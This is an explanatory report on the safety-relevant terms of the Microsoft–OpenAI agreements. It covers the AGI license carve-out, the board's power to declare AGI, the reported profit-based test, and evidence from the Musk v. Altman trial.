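# Safety-relevant terms in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreements, 2019 to 2025

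## The two companies, their contracts and what counts as a say over safety

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Microsoft, which sells software and cloud computing, became its largest investor in 2019 and had put about $13 billion into it by the end of 2023. In return, Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's technology, a share of its revenue and the power to veto some of its decisions. The companies never published the contracts in full. They replaced the main terms in October 2025 and changed them again in April 2026.

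Before it signed its agreements with Microsoft, OpenAI had pledged to put the safe development of very powerful AI ahead of its investors' returns. The agreements matter for AI safety because they gave a profit-seeking outsider some influence over how far OpenAI could keep that pledge.

### The nonprofit, the capped-profit company and the Charter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its board of directors answers for a stated mission. By 2019 the lab's leaders had decided that they would need billions of dollars for computing, so they set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. An investor could earn back a fixed multiple of the original stake, and everything above that went to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the multiple was 100, so someone who put in $10 million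 could take out $1 billion and no more. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds. (The contracts' term for the resulting ceiling is the target redemption amount.)

The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only those without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its mission came first, even if they lost everything they had put in.

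In July 2019 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that the cap on the company's returns from OpenAI was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". GeekWire, a technology news site, found the email among court filings. Hood expected Microsoft's real gains to come from selling cloud computing to OpenAI, which was not capped. Her view of the cap seems right for ordinary business success. The cap would have had much effect only in the case OpenAI's founders had in mind, where the company created orders of magnitude more value than it owed its investors.

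OpenAI states its mission in its Charter, a one-page statement of principles. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* covered it as new in April 2018. The Charter commits OpenAI to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't say how to test whether a system meets this definition, or who decides. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations or the occupations that account for most of the world's wages, and the Charter doesn't specify how autonomous a system must be. This vagueness did little harm in a statement of intentions, but it mattered much more once the companies had written AGI into a license as the point where Microsoft's rights stopped.

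Two other commitments in the Charter bear on the contracts. OpenAI declares that its primary fiduciary duty, meaning the duty to put someone else's interests before its own, is to humanity. It also promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This merge-and-assist clause is meant to avoid a race late in AGI development in which nobody has time for precautions. When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company, it added that it would merge even if investors received less or nothing. OpenAI's later essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented both the clause and the profit cap as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

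These were OpenAI's own promises, which it could reword. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described a new set of principles from chief executive Sam Altman that focus less on a future AGI and more on present concerns. By contrast, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft can change a contract between them without the other's agreement.

### The deals from 2019 to 2026

Every deal centered on an intellectual property license. An AI developer's intellectual property includes its software, trained models and training methods. A license is permission to use that property within agreed limits while the owner keeps it. In an exclusive license, the owner also promises not to give anyone else the same permission. A carve-out is property that the parties leave out of the license.

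Microsoft's license was exclusive, with two qualifications. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the merger decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, reports that OpenAI kept identical rights for itself and that the license excluded some property, including property related to AGI.

The main deals were these:

- July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion, and the companies sign their first development and partnership agreements.
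- September 2020: news breaks that Microsoft has taken an exclusive license to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year.
- March 2021: Microsoft commits up to $2 billion more, under revised agreements.
- January 2023: Microsoft invests $10 billion, under agreements due to run until 2030.
- October 28, 2025: the companies announce the October 2025 agreement as OpenAI completes its restructuring into a more conventional for-profit company.
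- April 27, 2026: they announce the April 2026 amendment, which ends the AGI condition.

The regulator redacted the amount of Microsoft's 2021 investment at the companies' request. But it published the $13 billion total for the three investments and the amounts for 2019 and 2023, which leaves $2 billion for 2021. Quartz gives the same figure in its report on the 2026 trial, and GeekWire's figure of "up to $2 billion" comes from court papers. Microsoft invested again in October 2024, and the regulator withheld that amount too.

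### Four kinds of say over safety

A say over safety here means any ability to affect how carefully OpenAI builds, tests, releases or shares its models. Most of the terms that give this ability look purely commercial. For example, a right to approve mergers is a standard protection for an investor, but it is also a safety term when the company has promised to merge with a safer rival in an emergency.

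British merger law distinguishes material influence over a company's policy from control of it, which offers a starting point for sorting safety-relevant terms. A party that can veto a proposal has influence, but control requires the ability to determine the policy. The Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it, after examining funding, governance rights, the supply of computing and the license. The regulator was assessing commercial policy, so its conclusion does not automatically apply to safety. An investor might steer a company's choice of business partners and have no effect on its testing, or the reverse. But the regulator's method does apply, because it looked beyond the legal form to what each side depended on.

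For safety, four kinds of say are worth keeping apart:

- Power to decide or block means that a company can make a choice itself or stop the other from making it. Example: under the 2019 terms, OpenAI's for-profit company could not merge or dissolve without Microsoft's approval.
- A right to be informed means that a company learns what the other is doing, with no vote on it. Example: from December 2023 to July 2024 Microsoft had the right to place a non-voting observer on OpenAI's nonprofit board.
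- Control over who may use the technology means that a company can open or close access for others. Example: the exclusive license prevented OpenAI from giving Microsoft's competitors the rights that Microsoft had.
- Bargaining leverage means that a company holds something the other needs and can trade on it, including in matters the contract never mentions. Example: for years OpenAI had to get its computing from Microsoft.

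A single term can supply more than one of these, as in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, but that its approval rights covered OpenAI's planned conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to GeekWire's reconstruction, a large financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of the year, and the conversion depended on Microsoft. The right to block the conversion therefore gave Microsoft leverage over everything else then under negotiation.

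The safety value of access to information is easy to overrate. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 about what Microsoft had gained over its three investments in OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that this included the right to embed 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees. Such a right would give Microsoft a lot of access to know-how. Its value for safety would depend on where those employees worked and whom they could tell what they learned, and observing a model's development would not give them the power to delay its release.

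OpenAI had a large say of its own. It told the British regulator that it alone determined which models to develop and how to divide resources among research and training, safety work and commercial products. The regulator agreed on the first point, writing in its description of the contracts that OpenAI decided which models to build and what research to pursue. Nothing in the published decision gives Microsoft a vote on how much OpenAI spends on safety, but the decision has many gaps. OpenAI's need for Microsoft's computers may also have limited its freedom to divide resources.

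### How outsiders learned the terms

Since the contracts are not public, almost everything about them comes from four kinds of source, none of them complete.

The companies' joint announcements are reliable in what they state, since both sides agreed the wording and a false statement about a deal this size would expose Microsoft, a listed company, to legal trouble. But the announcements can leave out important facts. Microsoft and OpenAI did not disclose the March 2021 investment until January 2023, when they announced the next one. For nearly two years, anyone relying on the announcements would have underestimated the size of the partnership by a factor of up to three.

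Press reports of leaked documents can include details that the announcements leave out, such as the wording of a definition or the size of a threshold. But readers usually cannot see the document, and cannot tell whether the reporter saw all of it, whether a later draft replaced it, or why someone leaked it. A reported clause is more credible once a second source with different interests confirms it.

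The British regulator had the contracts, both companies' internal documents and their answers to formal requests for information, so its decision is the best single source for the terms up to early 2025. But many passages are missing because the regulator removed confidential material when the companies asked. For example, one sentence on governance mentions a right that Microsoft has, but the description of that right is redacted.

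Even with the gaps, the decision is a reason to be cautious about taking either company's word. OpenAI at first told the regulator that Microsoft had neither influence nor control over it. In September 2024 it made a very different submission, about Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs, and it later gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers. By then OpenAI wanted to restructure and was complaining about Microsoft's leverage over the plan, so it had a new reason to stress its dependence. Both accounts may have been honest, but each suited OpenAI's interests at the time.

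The remaining source is the court record of Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, with Microsoft as a co-defendant. The suit made hundreds of emails, memos and depositions public. The documents date from the events, and their writers mostly did not expect them to become public, so they are good evidence of what people thought at the time. But GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of them, cautions that the exhibits are a partial record that Musk's side selected to support his claims.

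Witnesses at trial testify under oath and are cross-examined, but memory and self-interest still affect what they say. Microsoft and OpenAI were on the same side of the case, and neither had much to gain from airing a disagreement about what their contracts meant. The public could listen to live audio from May 4, 2026, through the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* page. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that the trial depended on whom the jurors would believe. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), which quoted her, found no decisive contract or message in the first two weeks.

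Paraphrased accounts of Microsoft's rights also differ. In Piedmont Exedra's summary of Nadella's evidence, Microsoft could take part in "major decisions" that affected its commercialization of the technology. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, quoted by GeekWire, describes Microsoft as approving changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. The memo is the better guide to the 2019 terms because OpenAI wrote it while the deal was under way, though it too is a summary and not the contract.

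### What the court decided

In his lawsuit, Musk argued that the $38 million he had given OpenAI came on the condition that it would be open source and remain a nonprofit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported the January ruling that sent the claims to a jury. Gonzalez Rogers left it to the jurors to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its responsibilities to donors, but dismissed the claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself at Musk's expense. Musk wanted as much as $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and an order unwinding the 2025 restructuring.

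On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, so its findings did not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims. The dismissal also covered Microsoft, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

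The verdict does not establish what the contracts allowed. The verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and never reached the allegations. Those allegations concerned what OpenAI owed a donor, and nobody had asked the court to rule on the limits of Microsoft's license or approval rights.

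Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling had surfaced by late October 2026. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thinks that findings of this kind can be appealed only in very rare circumstances, because the rule on deadlines is usually clear. If Musk won the appeal, the revived case would still be about his donations.

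## The license that stopped at AGI

On July 22, 2019, OpenAI announced Microsoft's first $1 billion investment. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it intended to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercializing them. Licensing would help pay for computing without changing OpenAI's focus, as building a product would have. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement why the licensing would stop at AGI.

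In its announcement the same day, Microsoft (2019) described a computing platform that OpenAI would use to "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence". Microsoft was therefore paying for machines meant to produce AGI, which it would have no right to sell.

### The wording and its two readings

OpenAI later stated the limit more firmly on a web page about its structure. According to the page, as quoted by VentureBeat, an AGI system is "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", and those terms "only apply to pre-AGI technology". The nonprofit's board would determine when OpenAI had reached AGI. The newsletter enlightenedspectator quotes another sentence from OpenAI's site, in which AGI is "explicitly carved out of all commercial and IP licensing agreements". The term "AGI carve-out" comes from this phrase.

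The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as a trial exhibit. It runs to 36 pages, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a copy of an item from The Verge. The item quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which is nearly identical to the Charter's, but does not quote the license grant. The best evidence for the license's scope is still OpenAI's public wording, the British regulator's summary and Microsoft executives' sworn testimony.

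"Pre-AGI technology" could mean technology less capable than AGI, whenever OpenAI makes it, or technology that OpenAI makes before it reaches AGI. Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI in June and finished a small speech-recognition model in September. Microsoft could have used that model under the first meaning but not under the second.

The testimony favors reading AGI as a cutoff date for the license. According to Piedmont Exedra's summary, Nadella told the jury that under the early agreements Microsoft had no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI was reached. That is a much bigger loss than being refused one system, because Microsoft would have been left with a fixed stock of models in a field where a leading model is out of date within about a year.

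The programmer Willison (2026) goes further in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describing the clause as making Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void" once AGI arrived. If that included older models, Microsoft would have had to remove them from its products immediately. OpenAI's public wording doesn't go that far, since a model like GPT-3 is pre-AGI technology on either reading.

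### What Microsoft would have kept

The carve-out let Microsoft keep every model OpenAI had already handed over. Altman described one such handover in an October 2020 text message to Musk, who had complained about the exclusive GPT-3 license. "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products", Altman wrote, adding that OpenAI remained free to release its work itself. The message appears in techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), which reproduces The Verge's list of exhibits.

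Microsoft would also have kept what it had learned, since no contract can make engineers forget how a model works. When Nadella listed what the three investments had bought, he named OpenAI's "know-how" separately from the license. An AGI would probably share most of its methods with the models that came just before it, so Microsoft would have known a lot about how to build one. But it may not have been allowed to try. OpenAI listed the independent pursuit of AGI among the things Microsoft "can now" do under the October 2025 agreement, which implies that earlier terms had restricted this.

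Microsoft's claim on profits did not depend on the license either. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on $13 billion invested, according to GeekWire. OpenAI's public description of the carve-out did not cancel that claim for profits from an AGI, though the phrase "other commercial terms" leaves it unclear whether payments tied to sales would have continued. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the financial columnist Matt Levine that roughly matches this structure: OpenAI's board builds a benevolent superintelligence, pays the investors "their capped return" and says goodbye.

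The carve-out also included no promise by OpenAI to keep AGI from other companies. Microsoft's exclusivity covered only the technology inside its license, so OpenAI could have licensed an AGI to Google or Amazon, or sold it to Microsoft on new terms.

### The safety argument

OpenAI wanted to keep AGI out of an investor's hands partly for safety and partly to spread the wealth. Kahn (2019) reported in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that OpenAI expected AGI to be worth many times the cap on investors' profits. Altman was still describing the structure in these terms in October 2022, when he told Musk that OpenAI had needed to preserve a way to "give the AGI to humanity". An exclusive license would have made it harder to spread the wealth, because Microsoft could have earned uncapped profits from its own AGI products.

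The safety argument has to be pieced together from OpenAI's early statements. It has three premises:

1. AGI is the most dangerous technology that OpenAI might build.
2. A nonprofit board bound to its mission is a safer holder of AGI than a company that answers to shareholders.
3. If Microsoft has no license to AGI, control of it stays with that board.

If all three hold, the license should stop at AGI.

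#### Is AGI where the danger lies?

In its 2019 post, OpenAI wrote that beneficial AGI could be the most important technological development in human history, but that technical success would not be enough unless AGI was also deployed safely and securely. A system that can outdo people at most work could plausibly also do more harm than earlier systems, through misuse or because its makers lost control of it.

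The contract's definition measures economic usefulness and autonomy, which are only loosely correlated with danger. A model might be expert at breaking into computer networks but poor at most jobs. OpenAI's post described "a sequence of increasingly powerful AI technologies", and a single cutoff near the end of that sequence gives no protection against the technologies that come before it.

OpenAI's founders had considered a trigger based on danger. In October 2015 Altman proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first two members, to act as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. A month later he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Both emails are in the exhibit list that techyes reproduces. These were proposals for a body that did not yet exist, and Musk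 objected to other parts of the November plan. Unlike the carve-out, though, they would have covered any kind of dangerous model and applied to OpenAI itself.

Brockman told Kahn in 2019 that OpenAI could also withhold technology short of AGI. He said that "OpenAI has the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and that if licensing a pre-AGI technology was "contrary to the mission, we won't do it". This would have been a much better safety term than the carve-out, because OpenAI could have used it at any level of capability without declaring that it had reached AGI. It's doubtful that this option survived intact. By the time the British regulator examined the contracts, Microsoft had an exclusive license with listed exclusions, and Nadella was telling reporters that Microsoft had all the rights. A right to withhold any technology at will is hard to reconcile with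 either, though an unpublished clause could have preserved part of it.

#### Is a nonprofit board a safer holder?

The two companies have different legal duties. A 2018 term sheet for investors, also among the exhibits, said that the nonprofit's directors owed their duties to the nonprofit alone and warned that it was hard to know what role money would play in a post-AGI world. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes a "legally enforceable duty to favor the interests of the public over investors". Nadella testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its shareholders, which a lawyer for Musk, quoted by California Insider, summarized as a duty to maximize profit.

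Fortune (2025) reported that Altman's brief removal in November 2023 alerted many investors to a possible conflict between the board's interests and their own. They had reason to worry because the nonprofit's duty was more than a formality.

But a duty to put safety first doesn't give directors the knowledge or the will to do it. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, says the nonprofit's present safety committee can halt a release but "may lack the will" to use its powers. The earlier board may have lacked the means as well. Nadella acknowledged under cross-examination that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. Others were better placed to know, but if the board had no staff of its own, it would have had to rely on the company's executives to judge how dangerous a system was.

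Some directors also had money at stake. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, was on the board in 2023, and in 2026 he valued his stake in the for-profit at about $7 billion, according to The American Bazaar. To address such conflicts, OpenAI had a rule barring directors with a stake from votes where they had a conflict of interest. It is unclear from OpenAI's public description whether the rule covered a vote on AGI's arrival, which would have changed the value of every investor's stake.

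Another objection is that no small group should have sole possession of AGI. Brockman and Sutskever made this objection themselves in September 2017, when Musk wanted to run the company. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. A board of six is better than one man, but the public did not elect it, and a company with outside shareholders and regulators might be easier to hold to account. OpenAI would presumably reply that the board was bound to distribute AGI's benefits, but Brockman and Sutskever hadn't accepted that kind of assurance from Musk.

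A simpler argument for the carve-out is that giving a second company the right to deploy a dangerous system can only raise the risk of a premature release, as long as either company can act alone. Suppose each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the system safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one deploys it is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, compared with 10% for a single company. In practice the gap would be smaller, because the companies would share test results and many of the same blind spots. This argument seems to require only that OpenAI be no more reckless than Microsoft, which is a weaker assumption than that the nonprofit is especially virtuous or its board wiser than Microsoft.

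#### Does withholding a license keep control?

In ordinary conditions, the carve-out would have stopped Microsoft from putting OpenAI's AGI into its products. A listed company that sold an AGI without a license would face an injunction and very large damages.

Under the 2019 deal, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI planned a platform inside Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, that would "scale to AGI". A trained model is a set of files, and the files of the first AGI would probably have been stored on Microsoft's machines. Running the system would then have required Microsoft's electricity and chips. Microsoft would have been physically able to slow the system down or switch it off without a license, although its supply contracts may have forbidden that.

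Musk was worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI" when he arranged for a lawyer to inspect OpenAI's documents in May 2023. At trial he asked whether anyone really wanted Microsoft controlling AGI, according to Michigan Public's *In court, Elon Musk accuses OpenAI of trying to 'have your cake'* (2026). His worry was fair with regard to who ran the computers, but misplaced with regard to licensing rights, since Microsoft had no license to AGI before October 2025.

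Rights kept by OpenAI stayed with whoever controlled OpenAI, which the premise also assumes would be the nonprofit's board. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous digest of the court filings, cites a January 2026 court order that says OpenAI moved substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property to the for-profit company in 2019. The order also says that in February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, and that one aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". OpenAI did not do so, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. If the plan had gone ahead, the carve-out could have kept the same wording while protecting a company run for its investors.

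### The carve-out in three cases

A model could give a novice reliable help with making a biological weapon but need constant supervision to do an office job. It wouldn't outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so it wouldn't be AGI under the contract, and Microsoft's license would cover it on the same terms as a harmless chatbot. OpenAI's board might be tempted to call the model AGI anyway to withhold it from Microsoft, but Microsoft would have good grounds to dispute that.

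Musk tried something similar with GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. In his August 2024 complaint, published by HackerNoon, he argued that OpenAI had reached the threshold of AGI. He cited Microsoft's own scientists, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early version of an AGI system. They had also called that version "still incomplete", which weakens the argument considerably. Musk objected that OpenAI had locked the technology down and published no code or report that others could build on. If he had been right about GPT-4, the carve-out would have excluded the model from Microsoft's license, and the remedy he wanted would have made it more widely available.

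Suppose OpenAI had built a system that was clearly AGI and wanted to sell it within weeks. The carve-out would have kept Microsoft from deploying the system but placed no restriction on OpenAI. It required no testing before release, set no level of acceptable risk and gave nobody outside OpenAI a right to see test results. OpenAI could have put the AGI into ChatGPT the same day. It would also have had a financial reason to hurry, because it would no longer have been competing with Microsoft to sell the same model. The nonprofit's board could have stopped the release, but that power came from its control of the company and would have been the same if Microsoft's license had covered AGI.

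If the license had covered AGI, the board could not easily have stopped Microsoft from using it. The carve-out contributed to safety in one case, where OpenAI had built an AGI, recognized it as such and wanted to hold it back. Microsoft could not then have insisted on using it.

The hardest case is a board that has good reasons to withhold an AGI but depends on Microsoft to keep the company running. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and had at one point contributed 98% of the capital in its for-profit company, as Wetter acknowledged in testimony reported by GeekWire. Invoking the carve-out would have cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, from future models and removed a main reason for it to keep funding the company. Directors who expected to run short of cash or computing within months might well have put off the decision, or offered Microsoft a new license to avoid a dispute.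 Nothing in OpenAI's public wording prevented them from doing either.

In November 2023 the board fired Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and within five days the board had taken him back. The dispute was not about AGI, and the threat of mass resignations mattered more than any contract. But a board that had to reverse its firing of its own chief executive would have had a hard time enforcing a clause that cost Microsoft billions.

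The carve-out still had value in this situation. Microsoft stood to lose a great deal if the board used it, which gave OpenAI leverage, and the rights Microsoft obtained in 2025 show that the two sides did eventually bargain over it. But this leverage helps safety only if OpenAI uses it for that purpose, and OpenAI could equally well have used it to get cheaper computing or the freedom to restructure.

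### Microsoft's view of the risk

Microsoft's executives treated the arrangement mainly as a business risk. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the operating system of its first personal computer in the early 1980s, and Microsoft later became the more powerful company in that market.

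Nadella testified in May 2026 about why the investment had felt like a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. In doing so, GeekWire reported, it was outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". Nadella therefore wanted access to the intellectual property that came out of the partnership, and he wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge. Both would have limited the harm to Microsoft from an AGI declaration, though neither would have given it the AGI.

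Nadella's best-known remark on the subject sounds far more confident. Shortly after Altman's removal in 2023, he told New York magazine that Microsoft would be fine if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow: "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." He added, "We are below them, above them, around them." Presumably "below" meant the cloud that OpenAI ran on and "above" meant products such as Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. According to The American Bazaar, when asked about the remark at trial, he testified that he had been trying to assure customers that they could count on Microsoft.

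That explanation is plausible, but it also means the remark should be discounted a little, since a chief executive reassuring customers won't dwell on the exceptions in a license. For the technology that existed in 2023, Nadella was probably close to right. Microsoft had the models, methods and hardware, and the carve-out for AGI took none of this away. OpenAI had not built AGI, so it would have had none to withhold if it had disappeared.

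Microsoft was exposed if OpenAI survived and built AGI. Microsoft had given up its own supercomputer to build OpenAI's, and it would have had to rely on older models to compete against an AGI. The October 2025 agreement removed most of that risk by giving Microsoft rights to technology developed after AGI.

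## How AGI was defined and who could declare it

How much Microsoft could lose under the carve-out depended on how AGI was defined and who could declare that it had been achieved. The companies settled these points differently in 2019, 2023 and 2025. In 2026 they stopped making their main commercial terms depend on AGI.

### The board and the Charter's definition

The 2019 contract used the Charter's definition of AGI with one small change. The Charter refers to "systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while the contract, as techyes quotes it, refers to "a highly autonomous system". On a strict reading, a dozen specialized models that could together do most paid work would be AGI under the Charter but not under the contract. With billions of dollars at stake, this difference could easily have led to a legal dispute.

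OpenAI's six-member nonprofit board would decide when a system met the definition. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises technology startups, told VentureBeat that in many circumstances it would be "unusual" for a board to decide this, but that this board owed its duty to a mission to provide safe and broadly beneficial AGI. That duty explains why OpenAI wanted the board to decide, but Microsoft's reasons for agreeing are less obvious. *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a Reuters column from early 2026, speculates that the concession was easy at the time, presumably because AGI seemed remote.

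The column also lists problems the directors would have faced in applying the definition. They would have had to decide which humans a system must outperform, whether anyone can measure its performance at a job without letting it do the job, and whether a doctor's work counted if the system could do it but the law kept it out of hospitals. Many jobs also have no agreed economic value. Google researchers had raised similar objections in a 2023 paper. Directors acting honestly could have answered these questions differently and dated the arrival of AGI many years apart.

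### Could Microsoft contest a declaration?

Microsoft probably had no veto over a declaration under the Charter definition. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) describes the board's authority to declare AGI as "sole". Windows Central reported during the 2025 negotiations that Microsoft feared a premature declaration and could respond by suing OpenAI for bad faith. If Microsoft had been able to reject the declaration, it would have had less to fear and no need to sue. Still, neither company has published the 2023 agreement, which could contain a procedure for objections.

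How well a bad-faith suit would have protected Microsoft depended largely on whether the board was sincere. American courts generally expect a party with discretion under a contract to use it honestly, and not as a pretext for escaping the bargain. If the board had declared AGI during a dispute over money, and emails showed that money was the reason, Microsoft would have had a good case. Its case would have been much weaker if the directors had sincerely concluded, after months of technical assessments, that a system was AGI, even if most experts disagreed.

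A lawsuit would also have taken time. Musk's took 21 months to reach a verdict, and a case that long would have outlasted at least one generation of AI models. Microsoft could have lost the market even if it won the case, unless a judge ordered OpenAI to keep supplying its new models in the meantime. Reuters mentions a five-year legal dispute in insurance over whether a 2008 hurricane had triggered a payout under a loosely worded bond.

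Musk's trial did not clarify the contract's definition. The Information noted on the day of closing arguments that the lawyers had hardly discussed AGI directly, though it was present throughout the trial. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had barred both sides from going into detail about its risks. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", she said.

### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a different test in 2023. According to the passage Willison quotes, they would treat AGI as achieved "only when" OpenAI had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Documents OpenAI had given investors put those profits at about $100 billion.

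The $100 billion profit figure is a lifetime total, but Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*, written without access to the original article, assumed it was annual. It concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever", because OpenAI had never made a profit and expected about $4 billion in revenue for 2024. A lifetime total is much easier to reach. OpenAI's revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to GeekWire. Five years at that level would bring in $100 billion, though profit would be far lower after costs.

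OpenAI also would not have had to earn the money first, since the test required only an "ability" to generate it. That makes sense for a clause about technology, because a company might build an extraordinary system and not release it. But it makes the test depend on a forecast instead of a profit figure that an auditor could check. A board that wanted to declare AGI could have commissioned a projection showing $100 billion in profits over 15 years, and Microsoft could have commissioned one showing only $60 billion.

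The published accounts differ on whether the profit test limited the board's discretion or gave OpenAI a second way to reach AGI. The Information's phrase "only when" suggests a limit, meaning that a declaration without the profits would have been invalid. Ticong instead writes that Microsoft risked losing access to future models once either OpenAI declared AGI or its technology reached a set profitability threshold. The Information's wording deserves more weight because its reporters worked from OpenAI's documents. But Microsoft's worry in 2025 about a premature declaration is hard to explain if OpenAI first had to meet a firm $100 billion threshold. Either the board kept some separate power to declare AGI, or Microsoft's executives thought that OpenAI could claim early that it had met a test based on "ability".

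### How the sums compare

The reported test depended on how much OpenAI owed its investors, and evidence at the 2026 trial included several of those amounts. The $92 billion return in a January 2023 Microsoft memo was Microsoft's target redemption amount. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) also covered this return.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay every investor in full (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The nonprofit counted as an investor because it had contributed intellectual property, which the parties valued at $60.8 million. The University of Michigan was also an early investor, according to Ground News' *Michigan’s $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes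 A $2 Billion Jackpot*.

| Investor | Contribution | Target redemption amount | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 100 |
| University of Michigan | $20 million | $2 billion | 100 |
| All investors | not reported | $275 billion | not reported |

The nonprofit and the university had the multiple of 100 that OpenAI announced for its first round. Microsoft must have had a lower multiple from the start, because at 100 its first $1 billion alone would have entitled it to $100 billion, more than the memo shows for all three of its investments.

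The $100 billion in the reported test does not match any of these amounts. It is far less than $275 billion, so it cannot cover every investor. The Information described it as covering the "earliest investors, including Microsoft", but Microsoft's $92 billion would leave only $8 billion for the rest of that group. At a multiple of 100, that would cover $80 million of original investments. The nonprofit and the University of Michigan alone would use up the $8 billion, since their amounts and Microsoft's add up to $100.08 billion.

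That apparent solution is probably a coincidence. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman was also investing in the for-profit company in 2018, according to testimony that GeekWire reported, and OpenAI was then trying to raise $500 million. Any sizable contribution from Hoffman or others on first-round terms would raise the total well above $100 billion.

A difference in dates might explain part of the gap. Luciano-Adams reported that Microsoft's amount was to rise with inflation, and from 2025 by a further 20% a year until OpenAI had paid it. At 3% inflation, $92 billion would become about $98 billion after two years, which a reporter could fairly round to $100 billion. If this explanation is right, the test covered only Microsoft's entitlement, and the mention of other investors was a loose paraphrase. No public document confirms or rules out this explanation.

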